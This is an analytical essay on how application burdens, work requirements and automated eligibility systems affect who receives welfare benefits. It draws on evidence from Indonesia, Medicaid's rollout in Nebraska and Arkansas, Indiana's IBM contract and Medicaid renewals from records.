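The strongest evidence that claimants can usefully select themselves comes from Indonesia. For *Self-Targeting* (2014), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government in 400 villages on a cash programme for roughly the poorest 5% of households, which paid an average of $130 a year for up to six years. Officials could not observe income, so they judged eligibility from about 30 questions on details such as the roof of the house and whether the family owned a motorbike.

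In half the villages, households had to travel to a registration site, wait, and answer the questions, which cost them about $1.70 in time and travel. In the other half, officials followed their usual procedure. They took a list of households from an earlier survey, added others that village leaders suggested or that they noticed themselves, visited the homes, and enrolled everyone who passed. Alatas and colleagues call this automatic screening, but it relied on home visits, not existing records.

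Poorer households were much more likely to apply. About 61% of households near the bottom of the distribution applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% near the top. Among the poorest 5%, 16% received the money in the villages with applications and 7% in the others. Among the richer half of the population, 1% received it in the villages with applications and 2.5% in the others. Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere. When recipients were compared within local areas, the gap fell to 11% and was no longer statistically significant. But in a follow-up survey with many more recipients, the gap was 18 to 19% with either comparison.

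These results support letting people apply more than they support making it hard to apply. Alatas and colleagues also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. Longer journeys reduced applications from rich and poor alike and did not produce a poorer group of recipients. This may be because better-off people take a bus while poor people walk, so each extra kilometre can be a greater burden for the poor.

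The better-off seem to have stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test. Organisers had told village meetings that the programme was for the very poor and had given examples of the questions. A household in the middle of the distribution had only about a 3.6% chance of getting the money if it applied, so even a small burden could deter it. The poorest households probably did better because they could apply even if they were missing from the official list, though 84% of them still got nothing.

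In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) reached a much less favourable conclusion about burdens. They studied the closure of 118 American Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decision. The two benefits are cash payments, one based on past contributions and the other means-tested, and both can bring health cover. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs later.

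Applications fell by 10% after a closure, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The share of applicants who succeeded therefore fell by about 7% (0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93). It would have risen if the extra trouble had mainly put off people with weak claims. The fall points to worse screening, as long as the remaining applicants prepared their cases as well as before.

The losses were largest among people with little education, low past earnings and moderately severe conditions. Deshpande and Li suggest that people with moderately severe conditions give up because they have less reason to persist than applicants with more or less severe ones. People with the most severe conditions are very likely to be approved and can earn little. Many applicants with milder conditions have few skills and poor job prospects, so the benefit is still worth the trouble to them.

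The added burden was fairly small for anyone with a car. Driving to the next office took about 10 minutes longer, and the wait there was about 5 minutes longer, but the journey by public transport took 37 minutes longer. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and only 4% to distance, with the rest due to other burdens of switching offices. Crowding also affected people who had never used the closed office, and applications in neighbouring areas fell by 4.6%.

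Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, using the government's own standard of disability to define who deserves the benefit. If only people with the most severe conditions count as deserving, the closures produce a net gain. Some American evidence also points the other way. In Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's SNAP trial, people who enrolled because of phone help were healthier and due smaller benefits than those who enrolled without it.

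### When an ordeal targets well

The conflicting results are easier to understand with a simple model in Deshpande and Li's appendix. Suppose an ordeal adds a cost Δc(needy) for the people a benefit is meant for and Δc(others) for everyone else. Each group's applications fall in proportion to its added cost, so targeting improves if

Δc(needy) < Δc(others)

and gets worse if the inequality runs the other way. A queue can improve targeting if the others have higher wages to give up. A complicated form will probably make it worse if illness or poor schooling is part of the reason people need help. The Indonesian applicants had to travel and wait, but an official put the questions to them. Many American disability applicants had to deal with long forms and medical records, and the closures took away the people who helped with them.

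Even time is not a reliable screen. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of the Indonesian study by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that an hour spent applying costs a richer person more money but may reduce a poorer person's well-being more. A queue is also likely to be a poor screen among people who have lost their jobs, because someone with large savings and someone with none may both have the whole day free and lose no wages by waiting.

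An ordeal is easiest to defend when it is short, takes no particular skill, and comes before an eligibility test whose result people can roughly predict. It also needs to substitute for information that officials lack. If the agency already knows what everyone earns, it has much less reason to make people queue.

### When software fills in the form

Suppose the costs of 40 and 80 in the first example came from completing a long form, and that software now completes it for anyone who asks. If the cost falls to 1 for both people, the needy person gains 99 by claiming and the less needy person gains 59, so both claim and the form no longer screens out the less needy person. An agency that had relied on the form would have to screen with data, such as wage records, or add burdens that software cannot take on, such as in-person interviews or supervised work. Otherwise it would have to pay everyone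 who now claims, which requires a larger budget or smaller payments.

This is an argument rather than an observed result, but existing models bear on it. Besley and Coate's result on observable incomes supports using data, since good earnings records would reduce the need to screen claimants through ordeals. Kleven and Kopczuk's simulations suggest that new burdens are a real possibility. When they made each unit of scrutiny more burdensome for claimants, the best programme used so much less scrutiny that the total burden fell as a share of the benefit. This implies that if software made each unit less burdensome, agencies might demand so much more evidence that the total burden rose, though they would also make fewer errors of every kind.

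But Kleven and Kopczuk did not model software, and the reverse reading depends on the additional answers being informative. The answers would be less informative if the software learned which ones win approval. Software would also not remove the stigma of claiming, and in the same simulations more stigma meant that fewer poor people and more people who were not poor received the benefit.

The Indonesian study includes the closest thing to a test of benefits that take no effort to claim. Alatas and colleagues used their survey data to simulate an asset test of every household, without applications. The recipients would have been richer, on average, than those who had come forward, because people who applied tended to be poorer in ways the asset questions missed. Removing even the small effort of applying would therefore lose some useful information. But longer journeys did not improve targeting,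 so cutting a long form to a few minutes' work might lose very little. Software could improve targeting if it replaced the help that the closed American offices used to give, because the people who gave up without that help were disproportionately those who would have qualified.

All this assumes that everyone uses the software. Suppose instead that only the less needy person has a program to fill in the hard form, which costs the needy person 120. The less needy person now gains 59 by claiming, while the needy person still doesn't claim. If the agency responds to the extra claims by making the form longer, claiming becomes even harder for the needy person but barely harder for the person with the software.

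## Work conditions and the reporting they require

Some programmes help only people who work, train, volunteer or look for a job, a policy known as conditionality. A person has to both do the required activity, such as working 80 hours a month, and prove it. Someone who works full time but never sends in the proof can still lose the benefit.

The largest current test of work conditions is in the United States. Under the 2025 tax and spending law, about 20 million low-income adults in 43 states (counting the District of Columbia) must meet a work condition to get or keep Medicaid. The condition takes effect in most of these states in January 2027. Medicaid provides health cover, not cash, so its lessons for income support are indirect. For example, people quickly notice a missed cash payment, but they may not learn that their health cover has stopped until they next need a doctor.

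### How people prove that they work

CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, accepts 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or a mixture of these. It also accepts half-time education or monthly earnings of at least $580, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

The agency first checks the data available to it for evidence that the person works or is exempt. If it finds enough, the person does not have to do anything. Otherwise, it asks the person for information. In Nebraska, they have 30 days to respond, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. They can send proof of their hours or claim an exemption, for example as the parent of a child under 14 or as someone too ill to work. If they do not respond, or their response is insufficient, the agency denies the application or ends their coverage.

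The first step matters most because it spares people the others. In *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 states early in the year about the records they planned to search.

| What the person has to show | Records states plan to use | Where the search may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A paid job | Quarterly wage data (25 states), Equifax payroll database (25) | Wage data arrive months late |
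| Gig work or self-employment | Gig platforms or bank accounts, with the person's consent (7) | Most states have no such link planned |
| Study | National Student Clearinghouse (10) | States were unsure how to calculate half-time attendance |
| Volunteering | Community-service records from TANF cash aid (7) | Most volunteering leaves no record that a state can reach |
| Serious illness | Medicaid claims (32) | New applicants have no claims yet |

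Officials in eight of the states estimated that data could settle the matter for 60 to 80% of current recipients. Simple arithmetic shows why the remainder is a problem. Let a be the share of recipients who satisfy the rule, m the share the data confirm, and r the share of the other qualifying people who manage to prove it themselves. If the data never confirm anyone by mistake,

wrongly stopped = (a − m) × (1 − r)
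rightly stopped = 1 − a

Suppose that 95 of every 100 recipients meet the work condition and the data confirm this for 74 of them. The other 21 who meet it have to send in proof. If 60% of them succeed, about 8 people wrongly lose benefits, compared with 5 who lose them because they do not meet the condition. If the data confirmed 85 people instead of 74, only 4 would wrongly lose benefits.

### The case for a work condition

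Supporters argue above all that work is good for people. Nebraska's Republican governor, Jim Pillen, said the rule would make people more self-sufficient and give them a sense of purpose (The Washington Times, 2026). In Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), the state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, described using the new information to refer people directly to job programmes. Supporters also expect the policy to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years.

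Another, political argument for work conditions is that voters may be more willing to pay for a benefit if recipients give something back. But the public apparently supports the condition much more than the consequences of having to prove it has been met. Polls by the health-policy organisation KFF in 2025 found that about two-thirds of Americans favoured a Medicaid work requirement, but support fell to about a third when people heard that most recipients already work and that many could lose cover over paperwork.

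The first two arguments partly conflict. A recipient who takes a low-paid job to satisfy the rule normally stays on Medicaid, so the government saves little unless their pay rises enough to take them off the programme. Large savings require many people to leave. The Congressional Budget Office, which calculates the cost of legislation for Congress, estimated that the policy would leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

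The economists' defence of work tests does not fit this policy well either. In Besley and Coate's model, compulsory work is useful mainly when officials cannot see what people earn. Under this policy, states check earnings first and use them to excuse people from further proof.

### Did people work more?

The closest precedent is Arkansas, which from June 2018 required Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to report their activities online every month. Those who failed to do so for three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. About 18,000 adults lost coverage before a court halted the policy in 2019.

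Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states for *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas*. They compared Arkansans in the affected age group with younger and older Arkansans and with people in the other states. The uninsured share of the affected group rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, while employment did not rise relative to the comparison groups. More than 95% of the people subject to the work requirement appeared to meet it already or to qualify for an exemption. At most one person in 20 therefore had any reason to change what they did, too few to move the employment rate much unless they responded very strongly.

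Many people did not know what was expected of them, and a third of those affected had heard nothing about the policy. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a review of the evidence behind the Congressional Budget Office's projections, also lists trouble with the reporting system and lack of internet access among the reasons people lost cover. Arkansas used automation to approve many people without paperwork, but Tradeoffs reported that most of those who had to file for themselves lost cover, which means r in the formula above was very low.

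Sommers and his co-authors surveyed the state again in 2019 and found that most of the lost coverage had returned after the court's decision, but that employment still had not risen after 18 months. In the meantime, more than half of the people who lost coverage said they had delayed medical care, and over six in ten had delayed taking medicines because of the cost, according to CBS News.

Surveys can miss small changes in work, but research on food assistance has used wage records. SNAP has long limited adults without children or disabilities to three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. In *Employed in a SNAP?*, Gray, Leive and colleagues (2023) studied the return of this rule in Virginia after a suspension. The rule then applied only up to age 49, so they compared people just under 50 with people just over, who should otherwise be similar.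 The rule cut participation among those subject to it by 53%, and homeless adults were especially likely to drop out. The researchers found no effect on employment, although some of their analyses suggested slightly higher earnings.

The 2025 law extended the SNAP work rule to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. Participation then fell by 14%, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, according to Associated Press' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). The fall was faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona the number of recipients dropped by about half, which officials there blamed on the state's struggle to implement the new requirements. These totals don't separate the work rule's effect from other changes, so the evidence from Virginia remains the better guide to that effect.

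Georgia, which had never opened Medicaid to most poor adults without children, took a different approach. In July 2023 its Pathways programme began offering them cover if they worked or did something similar. Nobody could lose cover they already had, but proving eligibility was again an obstacle. The programme enrolled about 8,000 people in its first two years and cost $110 million, or nearly $14,000 per enrollee. CBS News, citing the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute, a research group, reported that the state rejected about 60% of applicants, often because they had not supplied a document such as a birth certificate or driving licence. Georgia still covered more of these adults than before, but these figures cannot show whether anyone took a job to qualify.

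In Britain, unemployed people on Universal Credit, a cash benefit, must agree to a list of tasks, usually including job search and regular meetings with a work coach. If they fail to do a task without a good reason, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can impose a sanction, which typically removes their whole standard allowance for a time. About nine in ten sanctions in recent years have been for missing an appointment, and very few for turning down a job. DWP's own analysis of its records, *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023), compared sanctioned claimants with similar claimants who had not been sanctioned, and found that the sanctioned group took longer to start earning and earned less when they did. A problem missing from the records, such as a family crisis, might cause both the missed meeting and the slow return to work, but the result does not support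 the idea that sanctions get people into work faster. Researchers led by the sociologist Peter Dwyer separately interviewed 481 benefit claimants and other service users repeatedly over two years, and concluded that sanctions did little to motivate people to look for work.

Supporters can point to better results from the 1990s, when the American government tested welfare-to-work programmes on families receiving cash aid. *How Effective Are Different Welfare-to-Work Approaches?* (Hamilton et al., 2001) followed more than 40,000 parents, randomly assigned to one of 11 programmes or to a control group. Nearly all the programmes raised employment and earnings over five years, but the families were hardly better off because their benefits fell by about as much as their earnings rose. The programmes combined the threat of losing benefits with job-search classes, training and often childcare, and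 most participants were out of work when they joined. Medicaid's rule does not require such services and applies mainly to people who already work or are unable to, so a similar gain is much less likely.

### Nebraska goes first

Nebraska applied the new Medicaid rule eight months early, to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing recipients with renewals due from the end of July. About 70,000 people are subject to it. The state was well placed to make the rule work because it owns its eligibility software and, according to Gonshorowski, officials could confirm about 74% of people from data. Officials sent more than 75,000 letters, 38,000 text messages and 10,000 emails. Tradeoffs still found long waits on the state's helpline, and community clinics described patients who filled in a declaration online and then received the same form by post.

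In the first results, which run to the end of August, Nebraska refused 557 applicants under its Medicaid work requirement and dropped 533 recipients, a total of at least 1,090 people. These figures come from *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, a page by Nebraska Appleseed, a legal advocacy group that opposes the policy. In Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), Joan Alker, another critic, reported that 92% of those who lost coverage at renewal had failed to provide information the state asked for. The same was true of 84% of refused applicants.

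Nebraska has described its rollout of Medicaid work rules as very successful. A state spokesman told NPR that 86% of affected applicants had met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and that 93% of existing recipients had kept their coverage (*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026).

The two accounts seem to describe the same results for recipients. Alker reports that 2,449 people renewed through work or another activity and that 61% of those who kept cover were exempt. If the 2,449 made up the other 39%, about 6,300 people kept their cover. Adding the 533 who lost it gives roughly 6,800 renewals, of which 92% succeeded.

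Another 4,434 applicants failed to get cover for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained. If the 557 refusals are the 14% who did not pass, the state's calculation includes only about 4,000 applicants and must leave out this larger group. Many of them may have earned too much or been ineligible in some other way. But if even a quarter failed to get cover because of the new paperwork, refusals connected with the rule would be about three times the reported number.

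Some of the people dropped for missing information were probably ineligible under the rule, since those who do not meet the condition have little reason to answer the letter. Nebraska has not published how many were working or exempt. A later check of their wage and medical records could provide an estimate. It would be more useful than counting appeals, which Gonshorowski called the "ultimate bellwether", because people who did not answer the first letter may well not appeal either.

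Of the people who renewed through an activity, 97% did so by earning at least $580 in a month, so the test mostly confirmed jobs that people already had. Very few passed by volunteering, studying or documenting their hours, perhaps because few recipients do those things or because they are much harder to prove.

Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha with kidney cancer, diabetes and lung disease, told NPR that a hospital informed him he had lost his health cover. A call-centre worker then said he had not met the work requirement, and he cancelled a scan and other tests. The rule exempts people with serious illnesses, so he probably should not have had to meet it. Nebraska Appleseed says the problem was resolved only after he turned 65, following a delay of more than two months. No count of refusals includes a blind mother who, according to the group, considered having a medically necessary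 port removed because an official wrongly told her the rule would apply to her.

The 7% loss comes from a single check, so repeated checks could increase it. The state now accepts any one qualifying month since the last renewal, usually a year earlier. From 2027, renewals will come every six months, so a person with irregular work will have half as many months in which to qualify. If 7% lost cover at each renewal and nobody returned, 14% would have lost it after one year and 25% after two. The real figures could be lower, since people who pass once may find it easier to pass again.

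Later data are scarce. In late November, Nebraska Appleseed was still giving August totals, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* notes that federal enrolment figures for the state's affected adults arrive six months late.

### Delay, and an attempt at repeal

On 13 November, CMS offered states extra time before they must enforce the work condition. Until 30 June 2027, they may check whether people meet it without denying or ending coverage for anyone who doesn't. States have until 11 December to accept. Casolo (2026), in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, reported that four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the extra time a week after the offer was made. By the end of the month, the Associated Press found, about a dozen had announced that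 they would use it, while Iowa had declined and was due to start enforcing the rule on 1 December.

The offer suspends the penalty but leaves much of the paperwork, because states still have to ask about work and send notices. Jennifer Wagner warns in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* that people who read those notices may wrongly conclude that they no longer qualify and not apply or renew. She wants states to attach a cover sheet explaining the reprieve, and Congress to abolish the work requirement. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to repeal the Medicaid changes in their first 100 hours, but President Trump could veto the bill.

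### Work for the software

In KFF's annual survey, Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma said they were using AI for the new rule or planned to (KFF, *Survey Offers Early Look at States' Differing Approaches*, 2026). These six states want to use it to process documents, improve data matching and help eligibility staff. Another 21 states were considering it.

Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy of Stanford University have proposed a division of labour between software and people, summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). Software is well suited to questions that reliable data can settle, such as whether a county's unemployment rate is above the limit. Language models can also extract facts from scanned payslips or doctors' handwritten notes and pass doubtful cases to a person. Mello and Nagireddy are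 much more wary of using AI for judgements. Their leading example is "medical frailty", the exemption for people whose health significantly impairs their ability to work or volunteer.

Nebraska searches medical claims for diagnosis codes along with signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. A cancer patient recently in hospital will probably pass. Someone whose depression makes regular work impossible, but who rarely sees a doctor, may leave no trace in the claims. New applicants usually have no Medicaid claims to search, and a better model cannot make up for missing records in either case.

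A federal rule issued in June 2026 makes the question harder by requiring consideration of how much a health condition limits what a person can do. In 2027 the person's own statement will be enough, but from 2028 they will need proof, probably a doctor's note. More than two dozen states have sued to block the rule. A language model could find the relevant sentence in a doctor's note, but a diagnosis alone does not establish whether the patient could work 80 hours in a warehouse.

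States also have to decide how certain a prediction must be before they act on it. If a model estimates a 70% chance that someone is exempt, the state can approve them and risk a federal penalty for covering an ineligible person, or demand more proof and risk cutting off someone who is sick. Mello and Nagireddy expect predictive tools to force this choice. Greater accuracy would reduce these cases, but the state would still have to choose which error to accept in the rest.

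Letting software approve clear cases and leaving refusals to staff would avoid some errors, but it would not protect people who never reply, because their cover ends at the deadline without staff or software judging the case. Software that reads documents would not help them either, because they send none. Nebraska began by accepting people's own declarations, yet most of those it dropped had not supplied what it asked for. This suggests that reaching people was at least as hard as reading their evidence. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reports that 29 of the 43 states planned to accept declarations and 5 had decided against it. Accepting a signed declaration removes more paperwork than using software to read payslips, but it gives less protection against false claims.

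### When there are too few jobs

A work condition is supposed to reveal whether people are willing to work. What the agency observes is the hours they actually worked, which depend on employers as well:

hours worked = min(hours the person wants, hours employers offer)

Where jobs are plentiful, someone who works fewer than 80 hours a month may not want more work. After a large employer closes, two people who want full-time work can get different results because only one found a job. The test then measures local demand for labour, along with luck and contacts. People can volunteer or study instead, but states can seldom confirm volunteering from their own records.

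The Medicaid rule partly allows for this. States may excuse people in counties where unemployment is at least 8% or at least one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. Nebraska did so in Dawson County after a plant closed there. The exception applies automatically to anyone who has lived in the county at any time since 1 February 2026, and will last until unemployment there is no longer high. This is a good use of simple data matching because people do not have to prove that they could not find work.

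Hardship exceptions will not protect every worker. In the survey by Tolbert and colleagues, Indiana and Iowa planned to adopt none, while Missouri and Oklahoma had rejected the one for high unemployment. Twelve states were undecided.

The formula also works better for a local shock than for a broad one. When national unemployment is 4%, a county qualifies at 6%. If unemployment then rose to 7% in every county, the threshold would rise to 8% and nobody would be excused, even though work had become much harder to find. People who give up looking do not count as unemployed, so a county could lose many jobs and still stay below the threshold.

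It takes no account of occupation either. If software replaced most of the bookkeepers in a city where other employers were hiring, the county's unemployment rate might barely change. A former bookkeeper would still have to complete and prove 80 hours of qualifying activity each month while retraining or competing for unfamiliar jobs. Half-time study would satisfy the rule, but only 10 states planned to check enrolment through the national student database, so students elsewhere might have to send in proof.

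## Automated applications and renewals

Claimants' evidence usually goes into a computer system before an official looks at it. Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) describes the parts of these systems, based on interviews with 24 officials in seven American states. By 2025, 35 states let people apply for three or more programmes through one process, which can save claimants a lot of time. In a 2019 example from the civic-technology group Code for America, a mother in Connecticut who had lost her job would have needed more than an hour to apply for food assistance and cash aid, and another 45 minutes for Medicaid. She might also have had to borrow a computer, because the first form did not work on her phone.

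A typical system has six main parts, and an eligible person can get stuck at any of them.

| Part | What it does | How an eligible person can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Online form | Collects details of the household, its income and its expenses | The form does not work on a phone |
| Document upload | Stores payslips, identity papers and bills | Nobody links the file to the right case |
| Data feeds | Fetch wages and other facts from outside records | The wages are months old, or a surname differs between two files |
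| Rules engine | Applies the written eligibility rules | The code tests a family as one unit when the law requires a test of each person |
| Notice | Gives the result and the next step | The letter does not explain what is missing |
| Renewal clock | Starts the next check and stops benefits at the deadline | The deadline passes while a returned form waits in a queue |

Small faults add up. If each part worked for 98% of eligible people, and the failures were independent, about 11% would run into at least one. One fault can also cause the next. Suppose a woman's employer has her maiden name on file. The system can't match her to its wage data, so it asks for payslips, but the letter goes to an old address and the system closes her case when the renewal deadline passes. The file shows only that she did not reply. A caseworker who knew her might have sorted this out in a minute.

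### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for TANF cash aid, SNAP food assistance and Medicaid. Under the old system, a local caseworker guided each family through the whole process, and Governor Mitch Daniels complained of errors, fraud and very poor service. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. In most counties, online and phone applications replaced the caseworker. Cases became tasks in a computerised queue, so clients reached a different operator each time they rang.

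The rules on documents also became stricter. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so clients had to resubmit papers that the state held only as hard copies. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the resulting notices did not explain the mistake. The backlog of documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One woman with terminal cancer missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid and then her food assistance.

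The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. The other 33 counties kept their caseworkers, which gave researchers a comparison group. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used records on nearly three million recipients to estimate

log(enrolment in county c, month t) = μ(c) + λ(t) + δD(c,t) + βX(c,t) + error

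Here μ captures lasting differences between counties, λ captures events that affected the whole state, such as the 2008 recession, and X stands for population characteristics. D is 1 once IBM has taken over in a county and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of the new system. The method assumes that enrolment in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel without the new system, as SNAP enrolment had for 18 years before the change. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties because they were too unlike the rest.

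| Programme | Time between renewals | Enrolment after one year | Monthly exit rate | Enrolment six years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash) | 6 months | 24% lower | up 1.05 points | no difference |
| SNAP (food) | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | up 0.74 points | 3% lower, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid (health cover) | 12 months | 4% lower | no clear change | 2% lower |

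The rate of new enrolment fell by a similar number of percentage points in all three programmes. They differed mainly in how many people left, and TANF, which had the most frequent checks and required families to report every change in income, lost the most. Wu and Meyer found the same pattern among people who had been receiving all three benefits. Over three years, this group's TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% and its SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, while its Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. This suggests that TANF's losses were not larger simply because its families are poorer on average than people on Medicaid. Evidence from health cover may therefore understate how much a badly run system reduces enrolment in cash benefits.

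The Medicaid estimates are the least certain because they lose statistical significance when the analysis accounts for IBM taking over counties in groups. The evidence that some Medicaid losses lasted for years is therefore weaker than the evidence of a sharp early fall in TANF and SNAP.

### Who dropped out in Indiana

The Indiana results also bear on whether burdens screen out the right people. In the IBM counties, new SNAP recipients had earlier incomes 8.9% lower than would otherwise have been expected, which suggests that the harder application put off better-off people. But those leaving SNAP also had lower incomes, by 7.9%, and were more likely to have a disability in the household, so the same system apparently removed needier people at renewal.

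Wu and Meyer suggest that burdens deter both people who barely need the benefit and people who need it badly but cannot cope with the process. The first group is more common among applicants, and the second among people who stay long enough to face a renewal. This might explain why burdens looked more favourable in Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's trial, which studied new applicants, than in studies of renewals.

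The result for new recipients may partly reflect poor families reapplying after the system wrongly dropped them. These families would count as new recipients and lower the group's average income, even if the system had deterred no better-off people. Some of the people the system excluded were probably ineligible, since Indiana's rate of SNAP overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country.

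State officials in Indiana still made the final eligibility decisions, and IBM did not set the eligibility rules, so this evidence does not show what happens when a computer decides a claim. Clients lost a caseworker who knew their case and had to supply more documents with less room for mistakes. Mechanised processing contributed to that strictness, so the software's design was part of the problem. Most of the SNAP losses disappeared after Indiana replaced IBM's system with a hybrid that moved decisions back to local offices and let more clients meet staff, which fits the view that the loss of caseworkers and the stricter document demands had reduced enrolment. To isolate the effect of computation, a state would have to keep its caseworkers and document rules and change only how it applied the eligibility rules.

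### The arithmetic of renewal

If a share s of eligible people gets through each check and nobody who drops out returns, sⁿ of them remain after n checks. In the Nebraska example, s is 93%, so 75% remain after four checks.

In practice, some people reapply. If a share r of those who are off the benefit return between one check and the next, the share enrolled eventually settles at

r / (1 − s + r)

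With s still at 93%, enrolment settles at 91% if three-quarters of the people who are off the programme return in each interval, but at 78% if only a quarter do. An agency can therefore limit the fall in enrolment by making it easy to return, although people still lose money while they are off the programme.

San Francisco's SNAP programme provides unusually good evidence on how eligible people fail a renewal. Recipients had to complete an interview by the end of the month in which their benefits were due for renewal. Staff assigned interview dates in rotation to spread the work, which made the dates close to random. People with early dates had weeks to reschedule a missed call, while those with late dates had a few days. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, followed 39,702 renewals between 2014 and 2016. Each day's delay in the assigned date lowered the chance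 of renewal by 0.38 percentage points. People with dates at the end of the month were 11 points less likely to renew than those with dates at the beginning, a gap equal to 22% of the average success rate.

An interview date has no bearing on whether a household is poor enough for food assistance, so people who failed because of a late date failed for a procedural reason. They lost an average of almost $600 each in the following year. Three-quarters returned to the programme, mostly quite soon, but the rest stayed off it for at least a year. In the published version of the study, *Program Recertification Costs* (2021), Homonoff and Somerville report that these people were as needy as the average participant, so the late dates did not direct the money to needier people.

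Only 48% of households renewed successfully, and nearly half of those that failed returned within 90 days. The returning households had almost the same wages as those that had renewed on time. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) notes that younger adults, people with jobs and households with children are especially likely to drop out and return. These groups would include many recently displaced workers who had found part-time work.

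Recipients with late interview dates were just as likely to complete the first interview they attempted. They fell behind when they had to reschedule a missed one, and early text messages or voicemails seemed to reduce the gap. Homonoff and Somerville also cite research by Colin Gray, who found that long-term exits fell after an online system let recipients find their renewal papers and check their eligibility. His finding is evidence against blaming Indiana's losses on websites as such.

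### Renewing from records

An agency can avoid most of these problems by not asking for a form. In a records-based renewal, which Medicaid officials call "ex parte", the agency checks wage files, food-assistance records and other data it can already access, and sends a form only if it can't tell from these whether the person still qualifies.

The largest trial of this approach began in April 2023, when states started removing people from Medicaid again. During the pandemic, Congress had paid states extra to keep people enrolled. *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers 89 million completed eligibility checks up to September 2024. States ended cover in 26.8 million cases, or 30%. They ended about 70% of these, or roughly 19 million, for procedural reasons. Many of the people in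 those 19 million cases had probably become ineligible, but nobody knows how many. Federal forecasters had expected 40% of the white people and 52% of the Latino people who lost cover to still be eligible.

States completed more than 60% of successful renewals from records, but the share varied widely. KFF's *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* puts it at 90% or more in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island, and at 11% or less in Pennsylvania and Texas. Five of the six states with the lowest coverage losses completed more than 65% of their renewals from records. However, one of the six, Maine, had also stopped ending coverage for procedural reasons for a year, so the use of records does not fully explain the low losses.

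The share of coverage losses that are procedural, which critics often quote, can be misleading. In North Carolina, 85% of people who lost coverage did so for procedural reasons, compared with 70% nationally. But the state dropped only 13% of the people it checked, so about 11% of its checks ended in a procedural loss, against 21% nationally. A state that renews nearly everyone from records will drop few people, and most of them may well have been dropped for not answering a letter.

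*How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?* (Corallo and Tolbert, 2024) reports that the national records-based share of renewals rose from 51% in states' first month to 70% in their twelfth, while procedural stops fell from about 28% to 15% of all renewals due. Some of this fall was inevitable, because 17 states had started with the people they thought least likely to qualify. But the records-based share jumped from 57% to 68% in the seventh month, around the time CMS made states address a fault in their software.

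### One misreading in 29 states

Software in 29 states tested each household as a whole instead of testing each member, which affected families whose members had different income limits. Suppose a state covers parents up to 138% of the poverty line and children up to 200%, and a mother with two children has an income of 160%. The records show that the children still qualify, so the state should renew their cover at once. But because the mother's income is above her limit, the state sends the family a form, and if the family does not return it, the children lose their cover too.

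CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) initially counted nearly 500,000 affected people in 30 states. GAO (2024) later put the number at about 420,000, all of whom had their coverage back by January 2024. Illinois officials had not understood that federal guidance required a separate check for each person, so they had programmed their system without one. The National Association of Medicaid Directors said the issue had not come up before, although the requirement was old. States did not have to report monthly renewal results until 2023, and a child dropped in this way would have looked like any other child whose family had not replied.

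Texas was missing from the count because it renewed hardly anyone automatically, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) explains. It had already ended coverage for at least half a million children. Separate faults in the Texas system removed about 100,000 eligible people. In some cases, the system closed files without processing forms that people had returned.

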